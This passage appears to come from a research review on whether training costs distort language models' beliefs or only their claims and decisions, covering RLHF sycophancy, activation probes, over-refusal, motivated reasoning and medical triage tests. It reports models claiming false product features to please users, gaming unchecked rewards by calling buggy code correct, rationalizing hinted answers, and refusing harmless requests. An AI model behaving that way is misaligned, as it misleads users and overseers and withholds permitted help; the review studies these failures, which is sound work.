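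Models may also not express their doubts. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging had some connection with accuracy. But when a question left out information needed to answer it, only 5.7% of attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. A reward that discourages hedging could explain this, but so could a failure to notice the gap, and the study did not compare the models with their untrained versions.

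### Claims that part from beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked whether preference training changes what a model believes or only what it claims. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. They tested an assistant in a simulated shop before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear.

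| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In signal detection terms, the assistant's sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, so its claims became less informative about whether a product had the feature. Its criterion moved from almost exactly 0 to −1.2, which means it became much more ready to say that the feature was there. A well-calibrated observer with that sensitivity would choose this criterion if failing to mention a real feature were about seven times as bad as inventing one. Training plausibly penalized failing to mention a feature more heavily, because customers who could not check a claim would be pleased to hear "yes". The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

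Liang and colleagues also measured the assistant's beliefs separately from its claims, using the probability it gave to an answer in a multiple-choice question. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between these beliefs and the assistant's yes-or-no claims. It rose by 0.285 after training. They conclude that training weakened the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true.

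However, the index can rise even if claims still follow beliefs exactly. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it claims a feature whenever its belief exceeds 0.5, the index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, because the model now claims the feature almost every time, and a nearly constant claim correlates only weakly with belief. A threshold shift could produce the whole rise without any indifference to truth.

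On both readings, most of the change is in what the model asserts. The weakness is that belief was also measured from the model's outputs. RLHF rewarded conversations with customers, so it may have changed the model's replies there while leaving the way it answers multiple-choice questions largely unchanged. Researchers could look for a belief in the model's activations instead of asking the model for it.

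### How a probe reads activations

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave a model many simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and recorded the activations at one layer as it finished reading each prompt. They averaged the activations for true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction t. For a new statement with activations h, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

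σ(h · t)

The product h · t is large when the activations point the same way as those for true statements. A probe can also detect information that the model may never use. For example, *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested language models that judge claims posted by people with different jobs. Probes could recover a poster's job almost perfectly from the activations, and the poster's star sign just as well.

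Du and colleagues tested whether the model used the truth direction by adding it to the activations for false statements and subtracting it from those for true ones. This strongly shifted the model's "true" or "false" answers. They also tried directions from one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on another. A probe built on the pretrained version classified statements in the fully trained version with 81% to 99% accuracy, within 4 percentage points of the trained version's own probe on every test. The pretrained version's direction also changed the trained version's answers about as effectively as the trained version's own direction did. Post-training apparently preserved this representation of truth.

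That is evidence against a wholesale change in what the model takes to be true, but not against a distortion like Agent B's, which adds the same amount to every log-odds. Such a distortion would leave the direction unchanged, and simple, unambiguous statements would mostly stay on the correct side of the dividing line. Comparing the probe's absolute readings before and after training would not easily identify it. Sturgeon and colleagues found that moving from plain text to a chat format changed the offset of a truth probe's readings but not its direction, which is why they reported only the gaps between readings. Multiplying the odds would also appear as an offset, so a distorted belief and a new prompt format could look alike.

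Models' representations of other kinds of truth are less stable under post-training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements could also detect sycophantic lying, in which a model agrees with a user against the facts. It measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. In Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.74 for both before post-training and fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Training had moved the representation of sycophantic lies further from that of other falsehoods, but this does not show that the models came to believe the users.

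*From Leniency to Suspicion* comes closer to showing a changed belief. The pretrained model was slightly lenient towards claims from people in lower-status jobs, but after training it was slightly suspicious of them. The gap in the model's verdicts reached its full size of 0.010 after supervised fine-tuning. The poster's status also shifted the model's internal reading of truth, by 0.005 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.009 after DPO and 0.011 in the final model. Because the internal reading moved together with the verdicts, this looks more like belief distortion than a threshold shift. However, the effect is tiny, and nothing suggests that it arose because wrongly believing one group had worse consequences than wrongly doubting it.

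### Refusing requests that seem harmless

A model that refuses a harmless request may have mistaken it for a harmful one, or it may represent the request as harmless and refuse anyway. To tell these cases apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the formatting text that follows the request and marks where the reply should begin.

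When the model refused harmless prompts, its internal representations of them resembled those of other harmless prompts at the end of the request, but resembled those of refused harmful prompts by the end of the formatting text that follows. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later, and the error behind needless refusals seems to occur at the second step. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also nearly unrelated. Zhao and colleagues report that their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

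To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, researchers asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The harmfulness result is convincing because adding that direction made the model give the answer that normally signals acceptance. The refusal result is weaker because "No" is also a typical word of refusal, and adding the refusal direction produced "No" even when the request was to make a bomb. That effect could have hidden a change in the model's judgement of the cake. In the discussion below their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers agree that the direction may simply trigger words of refusal.

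Zhao and colleagues also studied models that had been fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, and found that the internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) cites later work by Anke and Perez-Almendros, who also found that recognising harm and refusing are separable.

These findings fit a threshold shift, or a learned habit of refusal, better than a belief that harmless requests are dangerous, but they do not rule out smaller distortions of belief. If training raised a model's estimated probability of harm from 1% to 6%, the request would presumably still resemble harmless ones, but the estimate would have crossed 4.8%, the threshold for refusing when a harmful reply is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal.

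Safety training can also make a model much better at refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, rather than just more likely to refuse. In the Llama 3.1 model that Du and colleagues studied, the refusal rate for plainly harmful requests rose from 21% before post-training to 98% after it, while the rate for plainly harmless ones fell from 1% to zero. Such plain prompts would not reveal over-refusal, which mostly concerns requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

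In the same model family, post-training preserved the direction for truth but largely replaced the one for refusal. Removing the new refusal direction from the trained model reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the direction found in the pretrained model left them at 95%.

### Reasoning towards a rewarded conclusion

Distorted beliefs may also appear in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Psychologists call reasoning motivated when a person starts from a preferred conclusion and gives too much weight to whatever supports it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning produces similar reasoning in models.

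An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained in five separate settings. The reward favoured a different behaviour in each: complying with harmful requests, choosing the safer of two options, choosing the riskier one, choosing an immediate benefit, or choosing a delayed one. Each setting had 230 to 238 training prompts. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses served as examples of what to do and what to avoid. Training went through the prompts ten times.

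Howe and Carroll then gave each model written principles that contradicted its training. For instance, a model trained to choose safe options was told to favour risky ones. They tested each model on 58 to 62 new prompts, and a larger language model rated the reasoning in its responses from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated).

As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and the ratings of motivated reasoning rose in all five settings. One model generated the argument that writing a racist essay would help society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. The rating model's score matched a human rater's on 27 of 50 examples from one setting and was within one point on 46. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so they could not estimate how much the results vary between runs.

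The prompts may have encouraged some of this behaviour. Except in the setting with harmful requests, Howe and Carroll asked the model to give the response it thought correct before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to defend that first answer. When they told the models to follow the principles strictly, the models complied more, but motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly.

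It is hard to call this a changed belief, because preferring money now to more money later is not a factual mistake, and neither is preferring a safe option. Some of the justifications do contain factual claims. One model, defending an immediate benefit, wrote that it might not need the delayed one in a year, which nothing in its instructions seems to have supported. But Howe and Carroll did not ask the models for probabilities outside these arguments, so the model could have believed the claim or only written it to support its choice. They note that motivated reasoning can be a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, in which case the model would in some sense believe its own distorted argument.

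The choice between a safe and a risky option would allow a direct test, because the expected value of each can be calculated. Researchers could ask a model trained to take risks for both values in a fresh conversation. If it overestimated the risky option there too, training would have changed its belief. If it calculated both values correctly and still recommended the worse option, training would have changed only its choices and justifications.

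Motivated reasoning appeared whether the reward favoured caution or risk, so it seems to result from a conflict between training and later instructions. A larger penalty for one kind of error, as in error management, could create such a conflict, but so could any other reward that conflicts with those instructions.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied models that receive a hint about the answer and then argue for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes on its activations predicted this behaviour about as well as a language model that read the complete argument. So the models had probably at least partly settled on their conclusion before writing the argument. They might still have sincerely believed the hinted answer, since a hint is evidence. The study also leaves open whether the features that the probes detected cause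 the behaviour.

### Separating the payoffs from the rest of training

Post-training changes much more about a model than the penalties for its errors. The model also imitates thousands of example answers, learns a chat format and becomes better at some tasks and worse at others. The largest change often comes before preference training begins. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through four stages and tested whether it could recall information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. A probe's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Someone who compared only the first and last versions could easily mistake the effect of supervised fine-tuning for an effect of preference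 training.

A cleaner experiment starts from one model and varies only the payoffs. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, did this with rewards that a program could check, rather than human preferences. In one task, a model had to say whether a piece of code was correct. Answering "correct" always earned b, because the program did not check that answer. Answering "buggy" earned r only if the model supplied an input on which the code failed.

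Let p be the chance that the model finds such an input when there is a bug. Reporting a known bug then gives an average reward of pr, so falsely calling the code correct gives more reward whenever pr is below b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven conditions, including code, logic puzzles and mathematics questions with an option to abstain. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model giving up on the honest answer, but most runs with pr/b well below 1 did. When pr/b was just below 1, some models recovered because training made their honest attempts succeed more often.

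A high reward for reporting bugs caused the opposite problem. When pr/b was 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the models applying what they learned from buggy programs to correct ones. A lower threshold for reporting bugs could also contribute, since at that ratio reporting a bug gives the higher expected reward whenever the probability of a bug exceeds one third.

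In one version of the logic puzzles, the researchers also checked what the models represented internally. The models had learned to say that a conclusion followed from the given facts when it did not, but a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the correct answer from their activations. The payoffs had changed what the models asserted without removing the information about what was true. A comparable test for human preferences would train copies of one model with reward models that differ only in how much they penalise hedging or needless refusal, and then measure each copy's probabilities.

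## Experiments that change the stakes and keep the evidence fixed

Bottman and Oblomkov changed the payoffs during training. Researchers can also keep a trained model fixed and change only the payoffs described in its prompt. The cost of missing a dropout doesn't affect whether a student drops out, so if a model's probability changes with the costs, the costs have distorted its belief, or at least its report. This is the most direct test of belief distortion, because researchers don't need to know the true probability or how the model weighs the two errors.

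### Two hundred cases and five pairs of costs

Yamin and colleagues ran this test in the study that included the 27-year-old student. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and wrote each case out as prose. They tested six small open models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family. Each model first estimated the probability for every case five times, with no mention of costs, and the average of the five estimates is its reference belief for that case.

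The models then received the same cases in new conversations, with costs attached. The cost ratios were 1/10, 1/5, 1, 5 and 10, which put the decision threshold at 0.909, 0.833, 0.5, 0.167 and 0.091. Each ratio appeared in eight framings: two described paying for protection, two described a bet or a financial contract, two described a choice between a certain payment and one that depended on the event, and two gave only the relative sizes of the costs or rewards. No prompt stated the threshold, and each answer had to include a probability and a decision. With two repetitions, there were 16,000 decisions for each way of prompting a model.

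Some difference between the new probability and the reference belief is unavoidable, because these models choose their words partly at random and give varying probabilities even when the prompt stays the same. Yamin and colleagues measured this variation by repeating prompts, then calculated the average difference that noise alone would produce:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the standard deviation of a single probability given alongside a decision, and σ_A is that of a single probability given without costs. The division by 5 reflects the averaging of five answers. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, turns the standard deviation of a bell curve into an average absolute difference. They then removed the floor from the measured change:

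excess = √(change² − floor²)

If both standard deviations were 0.10, the floor would be 0.087, and a measured change of 0.20 would leave an excess of 0.18. The correction is rough because it assumes the answers follow a bell curve, but the models favoured certain round numbers and about half of the repeated answers were identical.

When the models answered without reasoning first, the excess was between 0.16 and 0.24. Between a quarter and half of their decisions contradicted the probability given with them, compared with the half expected from tossing a coin. Larger models did only slightly better.

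Step-by-step reasoning improved decisions more than beliefs. It cut contradictions to 5–8% in three of the larger models, but the models' beliefs still moved by 0.10 to 0.27 with reasoning or worked examples. A model can therefore weigh the costs correctly but use a probability that changed when it saw those costs.

### The direction of the change

Error management theory predicts that belief in an event should rise when misses become more harmful and fall when false alarms do. Yamin and colleagues report only the size of the change, not its direction, so very different patterns could produce the same result.

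| Pattern | Belief when a miss costs 10 times as much | Belief when a false alarm costs 10 times as much | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As error management theory predicts | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The reverse | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Higher whenever the prompt mentions costs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The measured movement is large enough that it could include a strong effect of the predicted kind. A model that multiplied its odds by the cost ratio, as Agent B does, would move a belief of 0.2 by an average of 0.24 across the five ratios, and a belief of 0.5 by 0.30. But confusion caused by the longer prompts could produce similar numbers.

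There is some evidence that the models were confused. In another part of the study, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail in half of the prompts and asked the models whether they had enough information to decide. When the models answered directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. They would have been right half the time if they had always replied that the information was complete.

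Some of the movement might be reasonable. When the threshold is 0.091, the insurance framing offers a payout of about 1,100 for a premium of 100. A model that assumes roughly fair prices can infer that the event has a probability of about 9%, so if its first estimate was 40%, it has a reason to lower it. The bet and the financial contract contain the same kind of hint. Such hints would lower a belief of 40% when misses are expensive, whereas error management theory predicts that it would rise. The absolute measure would count both effects as distortion.

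The framings that state only relative costs are the best place to look for a direction in the belief shifts, because they contain no prices. Researchers could subtract the reference belief from the later one, keep the sign, and check whether the difference rises with the cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues plan to release the models' outputs, so this would not require a new experiment.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, come closer to testing whether stakes shift confidence in a particular direction. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the scoring rule from the abstention experiments and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100. As the penalty rises, a wrong answer becomes worse relative to needless abstention, so error management theory would predict that confidence falls. Average stated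 confidence hardly changed. Individual changes could cancel out in the average, but a general shift in one direction would show up.

The models' thresholds for answering hardly moved either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, nine of the ten models had an average stated confidence below 0.909 when the penalty was 10 or more. That is too low to justify answering the typical question, yet they answered almost every one. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference. When Wang and colleagues instead decided for the models, by applying the correct threshold to their stated confidence, all ten lost fewer points. GPT-5 nano's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The models had answered too often given the penalties, but the penalties had not changed their stated confidence.

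A signed measure is easy to get wrong. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance of success in 60 scenarios and, separately, for the chance of failure. Their score is

P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

They read a positive score as optimism and found positive scores in 14 models, with negative scores only for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But the score is P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure are swapped. A model that gives both a 60% chance scores +20 without favouring either. The score therefore measures whether a model gives too much probability to whatever the question asks about. The same tendency could distort an experiment on stakes, since describing a costly event at length in the prompt draws attention to it. Asking about the event in half of the prompts and about its absence in the other half would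 guard against this.

### Training models to keep their beliefs

Yamin and colleagues also tried to remove the shift in beliefs by supervised fine-tuning. The target answer for each training case contained the model's own reference belief and the decision it justified under the stated costs. The training data did not include what actually happened to the student or the machine.

Fine-tuning on direct answers reduced the excess movement to between 0.02 and 0.12. To test whether this improvement generalized, the researchers kept five subjects, including wildfires and heart disease, out of training and trained separate copies of the model with different framings left out. Unfamiliar framings added at most 0.02 to the movement, while unfamiliar subjects doubled or tripled it, though it stayed below its level before training.

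The decision rule, by contrast, transferred well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of framing. For five of the six models, contradictions between belief and decision were at most 3 percentage points more common on new subjects than on familiar ones. But when training had left out a whole class of framings, such as both kinds of bet, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated belief. The models had apparently learned to keep their estimates steady on certain subjects and to apply costs described in certain ways, rather than learning one general procedure.

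Fine-tuning on written reasoning gave the most consistent decisions but not always the most stable beliefs. For the largest Gemma and Qwen models, prompting the original model to reason kept beliefs about as stable as this fine-tuning did.

The training rewards consistency rather than accuracy. If Agent B went through it, the target would be its own belief of 0.71, so it would learn to report 0.71 more reliably. A model that passes the test afterwards could still hold beliefs that earlier training distorted.

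### Choices that add information to a stated belief

In their study of medical diagnoses, Yamin and colleagues looked for a mismatch between beliefs and choices without specifying what errors cost. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then, in separate conversations, diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 45% of those 40 have the disease but only 20% of the other 60 do, the model's diagnoses distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same risk. Whatever costs the model attaches to errors, it cannot be acting only on its stated belief.

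The tests covered GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, each on heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant colic. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the model's choice contained information about the patient that its stated belief lacked.

To judge how much this mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated belief alone, then from the belief and the choice together. The first column of figures shows how much adding the choice reduced the squared error on average.

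| Model | Reduction in error | Typical spread of repeated reports | Typical change under a scoring instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.097 | 0.218 |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. It was largest for Llama on diabetes, between 21% and 39%. The average reduction was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

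Random variation could cause some of these failures even if the model isn't hiding anything and has no consistent bias. If a model forms a slightly different estimate each time it reads a record, its choice reflects a second reading, and two noisy readings predict the patient's condition better than one.

The test also cannot detect a distortion like Agent B's. B turns every 0.2 into 0.71 and every 0.5 into 0.91, so its reports still separate all the patients that its choices separate. Nor can recalibration make a failing model pass, because it relabels the reports without separating patients who received the same one. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated beliefs, all 16 combinations still failed. In 15 of them, the choices contained more information missing from the reports than before, with increases ranging from slight to considerable. The recalibration method merges some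 neighbouring probabilities into one value, which may explain the increase.

A weaker requirement is that choices should move towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability of illness rises. Nine combinations clearly met it, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it. The results for the other six were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the stated probability rose.

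The last column of the table comes from an experiment that changed the incentive for the report. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that their reports would be graded with the Brier score, which gives no reason to change an honest report. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports changed about as much as they did between repetitions of the ordinary prompt. Llama's changed by more than twice their spread between repetitions, and on diabetes they changed by 0.25, compared with a spread of 0.04. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between the report and the outcome would be a harder test, because it rewards claims of certainty.

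### Bets, searches and commitments

If a model assigns an event a 60% chance and a market sells bets on it at a price that implies 30%, the model should buy. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested whether seven models bet this way on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first checked that the models understood the task by offering them mispriced bets on a fair coin. Six of the seven always bet on the profitable side, and Gemma 2 9B failed in two of four versions.

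On the real questions, no model bet on the side favoured by its stated or measured confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more than half the time. Each model mostly chose the same side whether it had to maximise expected money or a more cautious objective, so the bets were not random.

The market price is evidence, so this experiment does not hold the evidence entirely fixed. A model that starts at 60% might sensibly defer to the market and lower its estimate to 40%. But it should expect a profit from betting against the event only if its estimate is below 30%, so partial deference can explain why a model makes a small bet on the event, but not why it bets against it.

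Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. They did not assume a particular threshold for searching, only that models should search more when less confident. Most did, but the relationship was moderate, and for some models it was close to zero. When a user told them they were wrong, models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended ones they doubted. Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent across these tests (the average correlation was 0.17), although seven models are too few to estimate this precisely.

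Models' choices can also change when the prompt states the probability, leaving little to estimate. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), seven models gave advice on medical, financial, legal and career decisions. Switching between describing the same probability as a chance of gain and as a chance of loss changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of cases, mostly by making it more or less certain rather than reversing it. Cho and Koshiyama found that models asked for a stated probability repeat it exactly, so the wording probably affected how the models used the number rather than the number itself.

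A stated probability may reflect a decision as well as a belief. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, without telling them that they would later choose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Across eight combinations of model and question set, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The probabilities the models assigned to their answer options mostly showed no such gap. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with those probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness.

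If a stated probability partly expresses readiness to act, the costs of errors could change it by changing the decision, without changing the underlying estimate. This could have happened in the experiments by Yamin and colleagues, which asked for the probability and the decision in the same answer. The two often contradicted each other, which suggests that the models were not carefully fitting the probability to the stated costs, but a model might still write a number above 50% whenever it leaned towards acting. Reading the estimate from the model's activations before and after the costs appear would help show whether the costs changed its belief or only its report.

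### Costs in the prompt and costs in training

A model receives costs in a prompt as text, which it can treat as part of the problem, a hint about the world, or noise. Costs in training act by changing the model's weights directly, so they can affect a model that has never seen them described. An agent like B can therefore pass the stakes test even though training has distorted its belief.

A failure is just as hard to trace to unequal penalties in training. A model might raise its estimate of danger when a prompt mentions heavy losses because it learned from human writing that people mention heavy losses when danger is near. This could happen even if every error in training had carried the same penalty.

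Stating the stakes in a prompt shows which responses a model has learned. The models Wang and colleagues tested did not respond to penalties of up to 100. In contrast, the model that He and colleagues trained with varying penalties in its prompts abstained much more often as its confidence target rose. Fine-tuning by Yamin and colleagues also made beliefs steadier when costs changed. Sensitivity to stated costs is therefore partly a trained skill, and a model that lacks it may still have learned the error costs it was trained under.

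Experiments in which a model sees the consequences of its own errors within a conversation are somewhat closer to training than those that only describe the consequences. *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that most models became only slightly less overconfident after failing, even when failure was costly. But thousands of training updates could have a much larger effect than a few failures in a prompt.

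Researchers could train copies of one model under different cost ratios, then test every copy on the same cases with and without costs in the prompt. Differences between the copies' answers when the prompt mentions no costs would show the effect of training, and changes in a single copy's answers when costs are added would show the effect of the prompt.

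## Released models: what their mistakes imply about costs and beliefs

Developers rarely publish the penalties they used in training, so researchers have to use a released model's behaviour to infer how it weighs different errors. The most complete attempt concerns a health chatbot that told some patients with emergencies to see a doctor within a day or two.

### Missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. For each version, the service had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

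Physicians had judged that only the most urgent answer was right for 64 of the 960 messages. The service gave a less urgent answer to 33 of these, or 51.6%. But the 64 messages came from four descriptions of two illnesses. Of the 33 misses, 28 concerned an asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. In a further test on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the service missed none of 128 emergencies.

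A missed emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary trip to hospital, so a system that had learned from the real harm caused by errors should send too many people to hospital rather than too few. With asthma, the service sent too few. With the mildest cases it was too cautious, and told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to seek care. One of the journal's reviewers suggested to Ramaswamy and colleagues a cause unrelated to harm, which is that very mild and very urgent cases may be rare in training data. That would shift answers towards intermediate urgency.

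The service's explanations show that it sometimes recognised the illness without treating it as an emergency. It described one case as early or mild ketoacidosis but advised a visit within 24–48 hours. Its stated confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and among versions of the same description, confidence did not predict which answers were right. This was its confidence in the chosen answer, not a probability that the patient needed emergency care, so it depended on how urgently the service thought people should act as well as on what it believed about the patient.

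### Recovering an implied cost ratio

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked whether the service had failed to recognise emergencies or required too high a probability of an emergency before referring patients. They left out 384 messages for which physicians accepted either of the two most urgent answers. Among the remaining 576, the service caught 48% of emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of non-emergencies.

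That version of the service was no longer available, so they tested GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on, and five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability p that the patient needed emergency care. In another, it answered yes or no to whether the patient should go. Yamin and colleagues then fitted a standard model of noisy choice, in which the log-odds of a referral equal the expected cost of holding back minus the expected cost of referring:

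p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP = (c_FP + c_FN) × p − c_FP

Suppose the line that best fits a model's choices is 12p − 2. Then c_FP is 2 and c_FN is 10, so the implied cost ratio is 5. The line crosses zero at p = 1/6, which is the decision threshold for that ratio. A line of 24p − 4 would give the same ratio and threshold but more consistent choices. Only the ratio is meaningful, because doubling both costs has the same effect as halving the noise.

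When the prompt gave no error costs, all the models behaved as though a missed emergency was worse than a needless referral, but how many times worse varied widely with the model and how much it reasoned. At their default settings, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94–100% of emergencies and raised false alarms for 12–28% of the other patients. Applying each model's implied threshold to its stated probabilities generally reproduced 80–100% of its decisions.

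The models also ranked the cases well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 (guessing would give 0.5). Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models performed differently mostly because of how they weighed errors, rather than how well they could recognise emergencies. But the emergencies covered only two illnesses, so a model could score highly just by rating asthma attacks and ketoacidosis above most other complaints. On a larger set of 1,248 messages, which included the textbook emergencies and counted the borderline cases as emergencies, the models' AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.94 at their highest reasoning settings.

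### Stating the costs

Yamin and colleagues next told the models how much worse one error was than the other, with ratios from 1/100 to 100. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did too when they could reason first, but barely changed their thresholds when they couldn't. The two Claude models shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios.

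This shows that most of these models can change their referral decisions on request, but not that their beliefs stayed fixed. The researchers asked for probabilities only in conversations that did not mention costs. If a stated cost of 10 for a miss had made a model overestimate the danger, the fitted ratio would have risen just as it would if the model had shifted its decision threshold instead. This is possible, since the small open models in the dropout study changed their probabilities when the prompt mentioned costs.

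The cost ratio implied by a model's decisions also depends on the rest of the prompt. In their earlier work on four medical conditions, Yamin and colleagues found that adding a probability to the prompt changed the implied costs, even when the probability was the model's own estimate. Models became more decisive and deferred less often. When asked directly, models stated costs that matched only 24–58% of their decisions, compared with 61–82% for the fitted costs. Part of that advantage is automatic, because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match those same decisions.

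### What a threshold cannot explain

A different threshold does not fully account for ChatGPT Health's misses. Applying a threshold to GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same rate of false alarms, so no single threshold on those probabilities reproduces ChatGPT Health's performance. When the prompt described a miss as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in false alarms, whereas lowering a threshold normally increases both.

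Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that the service did not weigh errors consistently. Its instructions and safeguards, which OpenAI has not disclosed, may also have differed from the plain model's. The tasks differed too, since the service chose among four levels of urgency, including a visit within 24–48 hours, while the models answered yes or no. A system that leans towards middle options can miss emergencies when choosing among four levels and catch them when answering yes or no, without any change in its beliefs or in the costs it assigns to errors.

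In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) showed how much the format matters. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one version of each of the original 60 descriptions. Two language models converted free-text answers to the four-level scale. The table covers the four descriptions of clear emergencies.

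| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies scored as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Cost ratios inferred from these results would imply that the models valued patients' safety much less when they answered in sentences, even though the clinical facts were the same in every row. Every free-text answer that counted as a miss recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and many told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a test result was high or a symptom returned. A four-level scale cannot record such conditional advice. On a separately written asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three of five models chose the emergency department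 in 0–24% of trials when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time in free text.

The answer key is also open to dispute. The clinician who audited the free-text answers did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. If a visit within 24–48 hours was acceptable, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses were not errors, and its miss rate on the remaining emergencies was 5 in 32, or 16%.

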